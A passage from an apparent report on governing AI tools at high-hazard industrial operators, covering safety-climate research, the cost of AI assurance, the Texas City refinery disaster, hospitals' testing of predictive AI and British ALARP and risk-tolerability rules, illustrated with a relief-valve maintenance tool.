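Another objection is that the same person often rates the managers and reports the injuries. Someone who is angry with the company may rate its managers badly and also remember more injuries, so mood alone could produce a correlation. But Christian and colleagues found that overall climate correlated more strongly with injuries in medical and official records than with self-reported injuries, at −0.20 against −0.13 for individuals and −0.42 against −0.21 for groups. If mood explained the correlation, the link with self-reported injuries would have been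 stronger.

Management commitment had a correlation of 0.40 with how safely individuals worked, which looks stronger than the injury results. But in 30 of the 31 samples that compared individuals' views of safety climate with their behaviour, people reported on their own behaviour. The survey evidence is weakest on the step from climate to behaviour, which is central to Zohar's model.

Official injury records are also incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers leave up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, for example because they fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. If staff hide more injuries where managers care least about safety, the records make the worst sites look better than they are, and the true link between managers' concern for safety and injury rates is stronger than the recorded one.

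### Trials that changed what supervisors said

An experiment can establish cause better than a survey can. In Zohar (2002), *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, researchers repeatedly interviewed workers about how often their supervisor dealt with them about safety. Each supervisor received weekly results showing how safety ranked against speed and schedules. The section managers above them saw the same information and used it to tell supervisors that safety had high priority. The experiment therefore changed how managers dealt with supervisors and how supervisors dealt with workers at the same time.

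*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) reports a randomised experiment with supervisors at a heavy manufacturing plant with 364 workers and 14 paired work groups. Seven to nine workers per supervisor described their most recent conversation with that supervisor. Supervisors in the experimental group then received two individual feedback sessions on how well they combined safety and productivity in everyday talk, while the others received none. The programme lasted 12 weeks, and Zohar and Polachek surveyed workers eight weeks before it and eight weeks after.

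A later paper, *Communication in the Workplace*, sums up both experiments. When supervisors talked about safety more often and gave it priority over productivity, their groups' behaviour and views of safety culture improved.

The 2014 trial used random assignment, so old machinery and past injuries should affect both sets of groups alike. This makes it the best evidence that supervisors' messages change what workers believe and do. The intervention was only two conversations per supervisor, which a company introducing an AI tool could copy at little cost. But the trial took place at one plant, and eight weeks is a short time to find out whether a habit lasts.

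The trial also tested what happens when supervisors change, but not how a director gets them to change. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) found only a handful of studies that had tried to improve safety climate and measured the effect, and most of those had also concentrated on supervisors. The evidence for senior managers' influence is mainly correlational.

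### From injuries to major accidents

Almost all of this evidence concerns everyday injuries, which are a weak guide to the risk of an explosion or a blowout. Beus and colleagues found a hint that the link between safety climate and later injuries weakens as harm becomes more serious. The correlation was −0.26 when researchers included minor injuries and −0.08 when they counted only injuries serious enough for US reporting rules. The second figure comes from two samples with a combined size of 50, and the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

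Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) analysed safety culture survey answers from 2,876 people at 63 nuclear sites, nearly all of those in the US, and compared them with measures of how well each plant was running. Plants with better safety culture scores tended to perform better over the same period, but the evidence that scores predicted later performance was weaker.

This study covers the right industry and does not depend on workers' memories of their own injuries. But a poorly performing plant is still far from a reactor accident, and a bad year could have lowered the scores. The sample is also small, though no country has enough nuclear plants for a much larger one. With 63 sites, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and researchers who test many measures should expect a few to reach that level by luck.

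Safety culture surveys can be badly misleading, as one was at the Norwegian oil platform Snorre A. In November 2004, gas escaped from a well and rose through the sea around the platform, where a spark could have caused a disaster. Stian Antonsen, a Norwegian safety researcher, later compared a survey from before the blowout with the investigations that followed it. The survey had given a favourable picture, but the investigators found serious failings in how the company planned and managed the work.

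Hindsight may explain part of the contrast. Investigators who know that a well blew out will look for bad planning, and might also find some on a platform where nothing had happened. A single failure is also consistent with the pooled results, since many well-rated sites will have poor records when the correlation is only −0.30. But the case is a strong argument against treating a good survey as permission to go ahead, as a board would if it approved an AI system partly because "our safety culture scores are high."

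The National Academies similarly hold that any survey can show only the surface of a culture at one moment, and that surveys are most useful for starting conversations between leaders and staff. Low response rates can add to the problem. In the US aviation regulator's own safety office, 30% of staff answered the 2022 survey and 37% the 2023 one, whereas the US nuclear regulator gets 70% or more. Staff who distrust their managers may be the least likely to reply, which would bias the results in the managers' favor.

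### Why culture cannot simply be installed

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn companies against buying a culture programme along with their AI. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers and users can learn from past disasters, they write that a safety culture "is not an instrument to be deployed". Engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install, and expect each element to cut risk by a predictable amount.

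Kroll and colleagues think culture makes certain actions acceptable but does not carry them out. A good culture lets a junior pilot overrule a captain, but the decision stands only if the airline has already accepted that it will sometimes lose money to avoid a disaster. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers were free to warn about launching in the cold, and did so repeatedly, but they could not stop the launch.

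The common remedy of appointing an official critic has the same difficulty. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a designated devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not genuine or when colleagues saw it as part of the procedure. A critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. An operator that names an "AI safety challenger" without the power to delay a launch has probably gained little. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins goes further, arguing that companies should change their structures first and let culture follow.

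In Zohar and Polachek's trial, a small, planned intervention changed behaviour. This seems to contradict the warning, but both can hold if they concern different situations. The trial improved everyday conduct over a few months, while the disasters depended on whether anyone would accept a large and immediate loss. Kroll and colleagues rely on cases that ended badly, however, so they cannot show how often a good culture was enough to prevent an accident.

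### What changes when the operator uses AI

Research on this question has barely begun. The most direct attempt is *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, in which Barry Kirwan used EUROCONTROL's safety culture questionnaire to consider how AI assistants might affect pilots, air traffic controllers and airport staff. He had in mind assistants that could start tasks, negotiate with human colleagues and act on their own initiative. Aviation did not yet have such systems, so he could not survey people who worked with them.

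Three specialists in safety culture answered instead. The most experienced, who had worked on more than 30 surveys, judged how an assistant might change the answer to each question. The other two reviewed the judgements independently, and then all three met to settle their differences. They expected an assistant to have a high impact on colleagues' commitment to safety, on the handling of risk, and on whether staff report mistakes and are treated fairly when they do, but a low impact on management commitment.

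The specialists rated how much AI would change managers' commitment, so a low score does not mean that commitment has little effect on how safely a company uses AI. Kirwan gives senior managers a large role. He wants them to keep safety as the priority, make clear that people remain responsible for it, and have enough AI expertise in-house to form realistic expectations. Norway's offshore regulator has raised similar concerns about what managers know. Kirwan calls the results speculative, and the three specialists work in the same field, so they may share blind spots.

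His paper also describes how staff can be blamed whether or not they follow an AI assistant's advice. A pilot who crashes will look reckless for ignoring the advice or careless for following it when it was bad. Staff who fear blame either way may agree with the machine whenever the situation is unclear, and say less about their reasoning afterwards. On Zohar's model, the workforce would learn a great deal from the first few such cases. If a planner wrongly overrules the relief-valve tool and the company loses a day's output, every other planner will notice how the managers react.

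This kind of challenge is mostly voluntary, since no procedure can list every output that a planner should question. Christian and colleagues found that individuals' views of safety climate correlated 0.59 with voluntary safety behaviour, such as raising concerns, and 0.48 with following the rules. The margins of error overlap, but if the difference is real, climate could matter somewhat more for supervising AI than for following rules such as wearing a helmet.

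AI may also hide the conflicts that workers learn from. A crew sees a supervisor postpone a test to save time, but when software postpones it, the choice between safety and cost may lie in a setting that somebody at the supplier picked. Kirwan says that when assistants pursue productivity or lower emissions as well as safety, middle managers have to make sure that safety keeps its priority in the trade-offs. For the relief-valve tool, they need to know how much extra risk of a seized valve the software accepts for each test it saves, and directors who have never asked for that number have left an important decision to someone else.

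Kirwan planned a second survey for 2025, after about 50 pilots and controllers had worked with prototype assistants in simulators. EUROCONTROL does not appear to have published the results. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency surveyed aviation professionals about their attitudes to AI for its *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*. Respondents rated their acceptance at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two-thirds rejected at least one of the proposed uses, according to Aerospace Testing International. They also worried that people would lose skills as AI took over tasks. Their answers may help managers anticipate resistance, but they don't show which companies use AI safely.

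No study appears to have measured management commitment at high-hazard operators and compared it with the safety of the AI they use. The case for its importance is an inference from older research, mostly on injuries in ordinary workplaces. Researchers could test the link directly by surveying management commitment at a set of sites before each installed the same AI tool, then counting overdue safety tests and the wrong recommendations that staff failed to catch. They would need about 85 sites to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. The US nuclear industry has fewer sites than that, so several companies or countries would have to share their data.

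## Budgets: what AI assurance costs and what happens when money is short

A planner can challenge the relief-valve tool only if the company has paid for training and allows time to look into doubtful cases. Most assurance is skilled work like this, and much of it continues for as long as the tool is in use. If the company budgets for AI as a project with an end date, the later work competes for money every year with the plant's other needs.

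### What a safe deployment has to pay for

| Item | What it means for the relief-valve tool | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Representative data | Test records and sensor readings from this plant, including enough valves that had seized | Recurs when the plant changes |
| Qualification tests | A year of predictions alongside the old schedule, judged against preset criteria | Recurs after each major update |
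| Human factors work | Finding out whether planners with a normal workload notice bad advice | Recurs when staffing or the software changes |
| Integration | Connecting the tool to the maintenance system and securing it against cyber attack | Mostly a one-off, plus upkeep |
| Monitoring for drift | Comparing predictions with test results and investigating mismatches | Continuous |
| Retraining the model | Updating it with new data, then testing it again | Recurs, perhaps yearly |
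| Staff training | Teaching planners and technicians how the tool fails | Continuous, because staff leave |
| Fallback | Keeping a fixed test schedule, and people who can run it without the AI | Continuous |

Data and qualification tests are expensive because failures are rare. Suppose a plant has 500 relief valves, each of which seizes about once in 50 years. Yearly tests will find about ten seized valves. Even if an AI tool predicted all ten during a one-year trial, the company could be 95% confident only that the tool misses fewer than about 26% of seized valves. To get that limit below 10%, the tool would have to predict 29 seized valves without a miss, which would take about three years at this plant or one year at three similar plants. The trial also has to count false alarms, because a tool that flagged every valve would never miss one.

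When the tool rates a valve as healthy and postpones its test, the company doesn't learn whether the rating was right. It therefore has to keep testing a random sample of the postponed valves on the old schedule. These tests are a hidden cost of monitoring and reduce the savings from the tool.

The fallback is the easiest item to lose because nobody needs it while the tool works. The planner who knew why one valve had a six-month cycle retires, and the old schedule stops matching the plant. The company may not discover this until it has to switch the tool off.

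If the tool costs $500,000 to build, test and install, and saves $300,000 a year, it pays for itself in 20 months. If monitoring, retraining, staff training and the fallback cost $150,000 a year, payback takes 40 months, and over ten years this recurring work costs three times as much as the original project. A manager who wants approval therefore has a reason to leave it out of the proposal. The bill then goes to the maintenance department, whose head may have had no say in the purchase and has a cost target to meet.

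### Why assurance loses budget contests

Cohn and Wardlaw argue in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that safety spending is especially vulnerable to cuts because it pays off slowly. They add that serious accidents are so rare that managers struggle to justify to investors the cost of preventing them.

Suppose the $150,000 a year halves the annual risk of a $500 million accident, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It then prevents an average of $250,000 a year in accident losses, so it is worth paying. But a manager who cuts it and stays for three years saves $450,000 and has a 99.7% chance of seeing no accident in that time, so the cut will almost always look like good management.

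The calculation changes again if the company is close to bankruptcy, because its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth $50 million, the same spending saves them only $25,000 a year on average. They would gain by cutting it, and the neighbours and the state would bear the rest of the risk.

### Companies short of cash

Cohn and Wardlaw tested whether companies with less money have more injuries. They matched US government injury records for 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies, which owned 25,380 of the workplaces in the records. A one-standard-deviation rise in debt (about 22 cents per dollar of assets) was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 7.7% more in industries that rely heavily on physical assets.

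These figures compare each workplace with itself over time, so the link between debt and injuries is not just a result of dangerous sites borrowing more. Injuries rose after debt did, not before, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt. But cash flow and cash balances showed no link with injuries in the same comparison.

Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, and found three:

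- In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- The credit crunch of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due at that time.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses.

In all three cases, injuries fell when companies had more cash and rose when they had less. A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow shifted the injury rate by between 8.4% and 11.9%. Each case has weaknesses. The oil comparison relies on 150 workplaces at 19 companies, and the two groups' injury rates were already moving differently before the credit crunch. But the weaknesses differ from case to case, which makes them less likely to explain why all three show the same pattern. A separate paper, *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), also found that safety got worse when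 companies broke loan conditions and their lenders pressed for cost cuts.

Cohn and Wardlaw left out regulated utilities, which would include many nuclear operators, and counted everyday injuries. Airline data are more relevant to major accidents. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She counted events that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft.

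A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that means a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The margin of error runs from 15% fewer accidents to about 1% more. The estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own past, which counts against the idea that good management explains both profits and safety. The estimate was also larger, though less precise, for fatal accidents alone.

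The link was strongest for the smaller airlines and unclear for the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the regulator may watch them more closely. The difference between small and large airlines could be due to chance in the accident data, but it was clear in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a chemical company with one site is more likely to underfund its AI assurance than a national oil company is.

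### Targets and booms

Companies with plenty of money also cut safety spending when they are close to a profit target. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. According to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*, about one worker in 24 was injured each year in the first group and one in 27 in the second, which makes the first group's injury rate roughly 12% higher. The higher rate was associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can reduce at short notice.

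A shortage of money alone cannot easily explain this result, because companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than those that just met them. Pressure to meet the target seems to matter. Postponing the AI tool's retraining could close a $100,000 gap to a site's quarterly target, but not a $5 million one. But Caskey and Ozel measured discretionary spending as a whole, so they could not tell whether managers cut safety spending.

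Peter Madsen found a similar pattern in 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, the American university that published the findings, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's findings, because it implies that an airline far below its profit goal is fairly safe. Both could be right, because the studies cover different decades and Rose measured profit, while Madsen measured the distance from a profit goal.

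Outside scrutiny may also protect safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, and attributed this to analysts acting as monitors. Analysts' forecasts tempt managers to cut corners, but analysts may also notice when managers do so.

Extra money can make a metal mine safer or more dangerous, depending on where it comes from. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used swings in world metal prices to study US mines in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially. When a mine received more cash without a change in the value of its output, injuries fell. A high price gives a mine more money for safety but also makes each hour of stopped production more expensive, and the second effect was stronger.

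An operator in a boom can therefore afford a year-long trial of an AI tool but may still be reluctant to run one. If the relief-valve tool lets a plant skip a two-day shutdown for testing, the operator is most tempted to trust it when its product is selling at record prices.

### Nuclear plants under profit-seeking owners

Starting in the late 1990s, price-regulated US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies that sold power in competitive markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the others before and after the sales. It found that the sold reactors became safer and generated more electricity, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

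The improvement is uncertain. Hausman counted initiating events (unplanned emergency shutdowns), fires and serious enforcement actions by the regulator. These are rare, so her estimates are noisy, as she acknowledges in a summary for LSE (2014). A later re-analysis, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems with the shutdown data and found a much smaller effect. That effect was indistinguishable from zero when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Neither study found that safety got worse.

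This is consistent with the evidence from factories and airlines, because a plant can change owners without running short of money. The sales also changed what a shutdown costs. Hausman (2014) argues in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* that competitive markets give plant managers an interest in avoiding safety incidents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in revenue for every day it is shut, so its owner has a strong reason to pay for maintenance that keeps it running.

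The same motive is much weaker for relief valves and other equipment that can fail without stopping production, and for an AI model that has drifted and now rates bad valves as good. Profit-seeking owners will probably pay to monitor AI that protects their output, such as Equinor's predictions for rotating machines, but need more outside pressure to monitor AI that checks safety barriers. Shutdown counts would not show whether an owner monitors the first kind of AI better than the second.

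### Texas City

BP's Texas City refinery made over $1 billion in profit in 2004, more than any other refinery the company owned. In March 2005, workers restarting one of its units overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The excess flowed into a drum that vented straight into the air, and the vapour ignited near occupied work trailers, killing 15 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces the disaster back through more than a decade of budget cuts.

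The cuts began under the previous owner, Amoco. Between 1992 and 1999 the refinery's fixed costs fell by 52% and its maintenance spending by 41%. After BP merged with Amoco, its chief executive told business units in 1999 to cut cash costs by at least another 25%. One refinery leader considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City came close to the full cut by reducing inspection and maintenance staff, training courses, fire drills and safety committee meetings, among other things. Spending on equipment for safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45% in a year.

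The Board's chair told Congress that the refinery had cut training posts by nearly 75% (Merritt, 2007, *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt*). It had also removed one of the two operators who oversaw the unit that exploded and a neighbouring one, and in 2001 it gave the remaining operator a third unit to oversee.

Managers received repeated warnings. In 2002 a study ordered by the site's director counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and raised serious concerns about a major incident. It recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. Two months later BP's head of refining declared a financial "crisis mode", and the manager of the area where the explosion later happened stopped new training courses. In 2003 auditors described a "checkbook mentality", in which managers spent the money they had and did not address the remaining risks.

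In March 2004 a furnace pipe burst at a BP refinery and caused $30 million of damage. Staff had found the pipe thinning during a shutdown, but the site had restarted the unit without repairing the pipe. That August the refinery's process safety manager warned colleagues that such accidents are easy to ignore because they are infrequent. A few months later BP's refining leaders asked for a 25% cut to the 2005 budget. The site's leader objected and won back less than half of it.

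In January 2005 consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Unlike the survey at Snorre A, theirs detected the danger. They also found that the site leader was strongly committed to safety but that a lack of resources undermined this commitment. On 15 March, eight days before the explosion, the site's own safety plan warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

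The Board concluded that the causes were organisational. BP discouraged bad news, rewarded low injury rates instead of process safety, and failed to provide the people and money that the site needed. Managers knew before the restart that a level transmitter, a sight glass and a pressure valve on the tower were faulty, but did not have them repaired. According to Merritt, cost had also discouraged the refinery from replacing the old drum with a flare, which burns off escaping vapour and would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

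More money might still have gone to the wrong place. The 2002 study proposed spending most of its $235 million on storage tanks, docks and utilities, and gave no specific sum for the process units, one of which later exploded. Maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns. Industry benchmarks showed Texas City spending more on maintenance than similar refineries, so its managers set a target to spend 25% less. The benchmarks did not measure process safety, and they made the cost of past neglect look like overspending. An operator could make the same mistake with AI if it compared its spending on monitoring with a rival's and ignored how often each model had failed.

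In July 2004, the refinery's managers told BP's leaders that they would rely on people and procedures where possible instead of buying new hardware. They acknowledged that this left staff working within a "shrinking margin for human error", and said it would succeed only if the company invested in its people. The refinery had already cut its trainers and control board operators. A company that relies on planners to catch an AI tool's mistakes depends on the same kind of safeguard, and can weaken it just as easily by doubling the number of decisions each planner must check.

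The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) wanted regulators to require refineries and chemical plants to evaluate the safety impact of budget cuts, although its report covers one disaster and cannot show how often such cuts lead to accidents. By the same principle, an operator that halves the team monitoring a model for drift should review that decision as carefully as it would review removing an alarm.

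### How hospitals test their AI

US hospitals have reported in detail how they check their AI, though they are only a comparison for high-hazard operators, because a faulty prediction usually harms one patient at a time. In a 2025 Health Affairs study, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly to forecast how patients' health would develop (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*). Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested them for bias, which means working less well for some patients than for others.

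Testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to a larger group, according to Healthcare Dive. Nong told McDill that rural and other poorly resourced hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that developers may have designed for very different patients. The hospitals that most need to test a model on their own patients are therefore the least likely to do so. A small chemical company that buys a maintenance model trained on another firm's equipment is in a similar position.

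Money is only one possible reason some hospitals don't test their AI for accuracy and bias. Nong's team also mentioned that hospitals may lack technical skill, underestimate the harm, or believe that nobody requires testing, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. A hospital that builds a model has to employ people who can test it, and a group of 20 hospitals can share the cost. The survey cannot separate the effects of profit and expertise.

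*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports newer figures from the same annual survey. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. The table gives the share of those hospitals that carried out each check.

| Check | Some or all models, 2023 | Some or all models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
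|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% |

Nong's figures are close to the 2023 figures for "all or most models", so she probably did not count hospitals that tested only a few. Testing became more thorough within a year on either measure. But roughly two in five hospitals did not report monitoring most of their models after launch, when the project money has usually run out.

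The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's IT, typically its chief information officer. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested its models for accuracy, and 18% did not know whether it monitored them. Hardly any said that their hospital did neither. Where testing is missing, often no one senior seems to be keeping track of it.

Testing is probably less common than these figures suggest, because only 51% of hospitals answered in 2024 and those that did were reporting on themselves. But many of the models handle billing and appointments, where skipping a test endangers nobody.

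Testing is also easier for a hospital than for a plant. A hospital that discharges 10,000 patients a year can check 10,000 predictions about who will soon return, while the plant with 500 relief valves has only about ten failures to check against. High-hazard operators' stricter regulators and longer tradition of engineering tests may make up for this, but the hospital figures are not evidence either way.

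### Keeping track of the money

Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies generally do not track safety spending, so a company's accountants might be unable to tell its board how much it spends on assurance for every dollar it spends on AI. They cite one drilling company, Patterson-UTI, which estimated that it spent $150 million, or 7% of its income, on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010. That figure covers safety in general, not AI.

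Even an accurate ratio could mislead. Texas City's maintenance budget grew because equipment kept breaking, and an AI assurance budget can likewise grow because engineers are repairing a bad model. A low ratio might mean neglect, or a simple tool that needs little checking. Directors would learn more by checking whether the work was done: how many postponed valves the company tested as a check, how late the last retraining was, and when staff last ran the plant's schedule without the tool.

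British law requires an operator to pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which limits how far it can cut spending. Within that limit, when the board approves a project, it can also approve recurring funding for as long as the tool runs and make the tool's use conditional on that funding. If the money for monitoring then runs out, the company has to switch the tool off and return to the fixed schedule, which it can do safely only if it has kept paying for that fallback.

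## Risk appetite: deciding how much AI risk to accept

Even if a company pays for every item of assurance, the relief-valve tool may still rate a seized valve as healthy. The directors have to decide how much of that risk to accept, then turn their decision into a rule that a planner can apply when the tool recommends postponing a test.

### From a board's statement to a rule on site

Many boards record their decision in a risk appetite statement. The British Treasury's scale for this has five levels: averse, minimalist, cautious, open and hungry. ONR applies the scale to its own affairs and gives its levels for 2025/26 on its *Risk management* page. It is minimalist about the health and safety of its staff, cautious about technology, and open about how it recruits and develops people. Its board reviews the levels every year.

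An operator could adopt the same scale, but the words alone would not help a planner, because the relief-valve tool is a new technology, a way to save money and a change to a safety barrier. If the board is "open" to innovation and "minimalist" about major accidents, the planner has two conflicting answers and will probably follow the one that the site manager's bonus depends on.

A usable rule needs a quantity, a limit and a person who can approve exceptions. In the earlier example, about 1% of valves were unable to open at any given moment with yearly tests, and about 2% with tests every two years. Suppose the board sets a limit of 1.2% for the whole site. Until a trial shows otherwise, the company should assume that the tool picks valves no better than chance. On that assumption, 100 of the plant's 500 valves can move to a two-year interval.

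The planner can now put no more than 100 valves on the longer interval, and the engineering manager must sign off on any valve whose test the tool proposes to postpone twice. The directors may never have discussed the 100-valve limit, but it follows from their choice of 1.2%. British law may not allow that choice, however, because the plant already achieves 1%.

### Gross disproportion

The ALARP test, which lets a company refuse a safety measure only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The court counted time and trouble as costs, as well as money. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide by the regulator ONR for its inspectors, reduces the test to two questions: what more could the company do, and why shouldn't it?

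To compare money with lives, the company needs a value for preventing a death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. That includes £1,694,000 for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers costs such as lost output. The employer bears £111,200 of the total, about 5%, so a company that counted only its own losses would spend far too little on prevention.

HSE's usual example of a grossly disproportionate cost, repeated in IMechE's *How engineering firms balance safety measures and cost*, is spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees. At HSE's current value of £1,300 for a minor injury, the cost is about 150 times the benefit. Spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that would kill 150 people would clearly be proportionate.

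Most cases lie in between, and no court has said where "gross" begins. Regulators start from figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He proposed a factor of up to three for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, about two where the risk is low and about ten where it is high. At a factor of ten, a company must be willing to spend up to £10 to avert £1 of harm. ONR takes ten as its starting point for high risks but judges each case separately (*Risk-informed regulatory decision-making*, 2024).

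A board cannot use some of the arguments it might want to. ONR ignores whether a company can afford a measure and holds small companies to the same standard as large ones. It accepts that a company cannot do everything at once, so a shortage of engineers may justify doing a job later. Benefits to the nation, such as "keeping the lights on", do not count either. A company also cannot rely on a cost-benefit calculation alone, or use one to reject relevant good practice (the controls that regulators already accept in similar circumstances).

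There is little established practice for AI in safety roles. In novel cases, ONR treats any existing practice as a starting point and expects the company to compare options, beginning with the safest. A board may therefore accept less risk than ALARP allows, but not more.

### The British tolerability limits

HSE also sorts risks into three regions by how likely they are to kill a given person in a year, using figures it published in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

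| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | What regulators expect |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Urgent action, and usually a halt to the activity |
| Tolerable | Between these limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | Proof that the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Little regulatory attention, but the ALARP duty remains |

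For a single accident that could kill 50 or more people, HSE puts the upper limit at 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE still relies on this framework but does not offer it as guidance for companies. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues observe in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry uses it widely anyway.

ONR uses "tolerable" for a risk that society will live with in return for some benefit, as long as somebody controls it properly and reduces it where possible, so the term should not be treated as permission. The legal duty to reduce risk applies in all three risk regions, and a company can break the law over a tiny risk if it ignores a cheap way to reduce it.

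Another mistake is to apply the limits to each tool separately, because a board that approves tools one at a time may never see their combined risk. If ten AI tools each add 1 in 20,000 to the same worker's annual risk, together they add 1 in 2,000, which is half of what the upper limit allows.

### Reverse ALARP and the replacement of staff

Companies normally use ALARP to determine when they must add a safeguard. In reverse ALARP, they use the same arithmetic to justify removing one, on the grounds that the saving is large compared with the extra risk.

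Suppose a control room has two operators on every shift, and an AI supplier offers to replace one of them. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, who might cost £300,000 a year. If the second operator cuts the yearly chance of a ten-death accident by 1 in 10,000, the post saves 0.001 lives a year on average, worth £2,264. Removing the post would save more than 130 times that amount, so on this arithmetic the operator should be replaced.

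Almost any post would fail such a test. At a factor of ten, this one would pass only if it prevented a ten-death accident about once every 750 years. Few individual posts can be shown to do that, but a plant that removed every post that failed would not have the staff to operate.

British regulators reject the argument. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn HSE circular for inspectors of hazardous installations, described relaxing a safeguard as exceptional. Doing so might be justified if a substance turned out to be far less toxic than scientists had thought, or if far fewer people were at risk. Inspectors could not accept an option that protected people less merely because it was much cheaper. In its current guide, ONR does not usually accept less protection than good practice already provides.

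The regulators' position is easier to defend in practice than in logic. The company chooses the estimates, benefits if they are too low, and can repeat the argument to remove one safeguard after another. But if a safeguard costs 130 times what it is worth, a new plant might not have to install it, so making an old plant keep it seems inconsistent. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply where the safeguard is established good practice, because a new plant would need it too.

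The £300,000 therefore has no bearing on whether a company can justify replacing staff with AI. The company has to show that one operator with the AI protects the plant at least as well as two operators did. This means listing what the second operator does, including jobs that no procedure mentions, such as noticing a smell or catching a colleague's slip. In an emergency, one operator may shut down the unit while the other calls the fire service. The AI may also depend on the same instruments as the remaining operator, so a faulty level transmitter, like the one at Texas City, could give both a false reading.

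Regulators do not generally prefer people to machines. ONR ranks automatic protection above manually started protection, and engineered safeguards above procedures. In its circular, HSE expected companies to adopt new technology that reduced risk, unless the cost was grossly disproportionate. ALARP can therefore require a company to add an AI system that detects leaks, while preventing it from using that system to justify dismissing the people who look for leaks now.

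The same reasoning applies to the relief valves. To keep the site average at 1% of valves unable to open while 100 valves move to two-year tests, the company could test 200 others every six months, which leaves about 0.5% of those unable to open. But it would then carry out 650 tests a year instead of 500. If the tool selects valves no better than chance, keeping the plant equally safe costs more than the old schedule did. The company can save money without adding risk only if the tool can tell good valves from bad ones, and it can find that out only by testing the tool.

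### What an independent alarm is worth

Suppose an AI system monitors a chemical reactor and warns the operators when pressure starts to rise dangerously. Such a rise happens about once in 50 years. The company estimates that the AI would miss one in 100 of these rises, and that a missed rise would kill ten people. The yearly chance of the accident is then 1/50 × 1/100, or 2 in 10,000.

For £150,000 the company could install a simple alarm with its own pressure sensor, which would catch almost everything the AI missed for 20 years. It would prevent an average of 10 × 0.0002 × 20 = 0.04 deaths over that period. At £2,264,000 per death prevented, the benefit is £90,560. The alarm costs about 1.7 times that, well below a factor of ten, so the company must buy it, and would have to even at a factor of two.

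But the estimate may be wrong. HSE warned in its circular that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

| Yearly cut in the chance of the accident | Deaths prevented in 20 years | Value | Cost divided by value | Result at a factor of ten |
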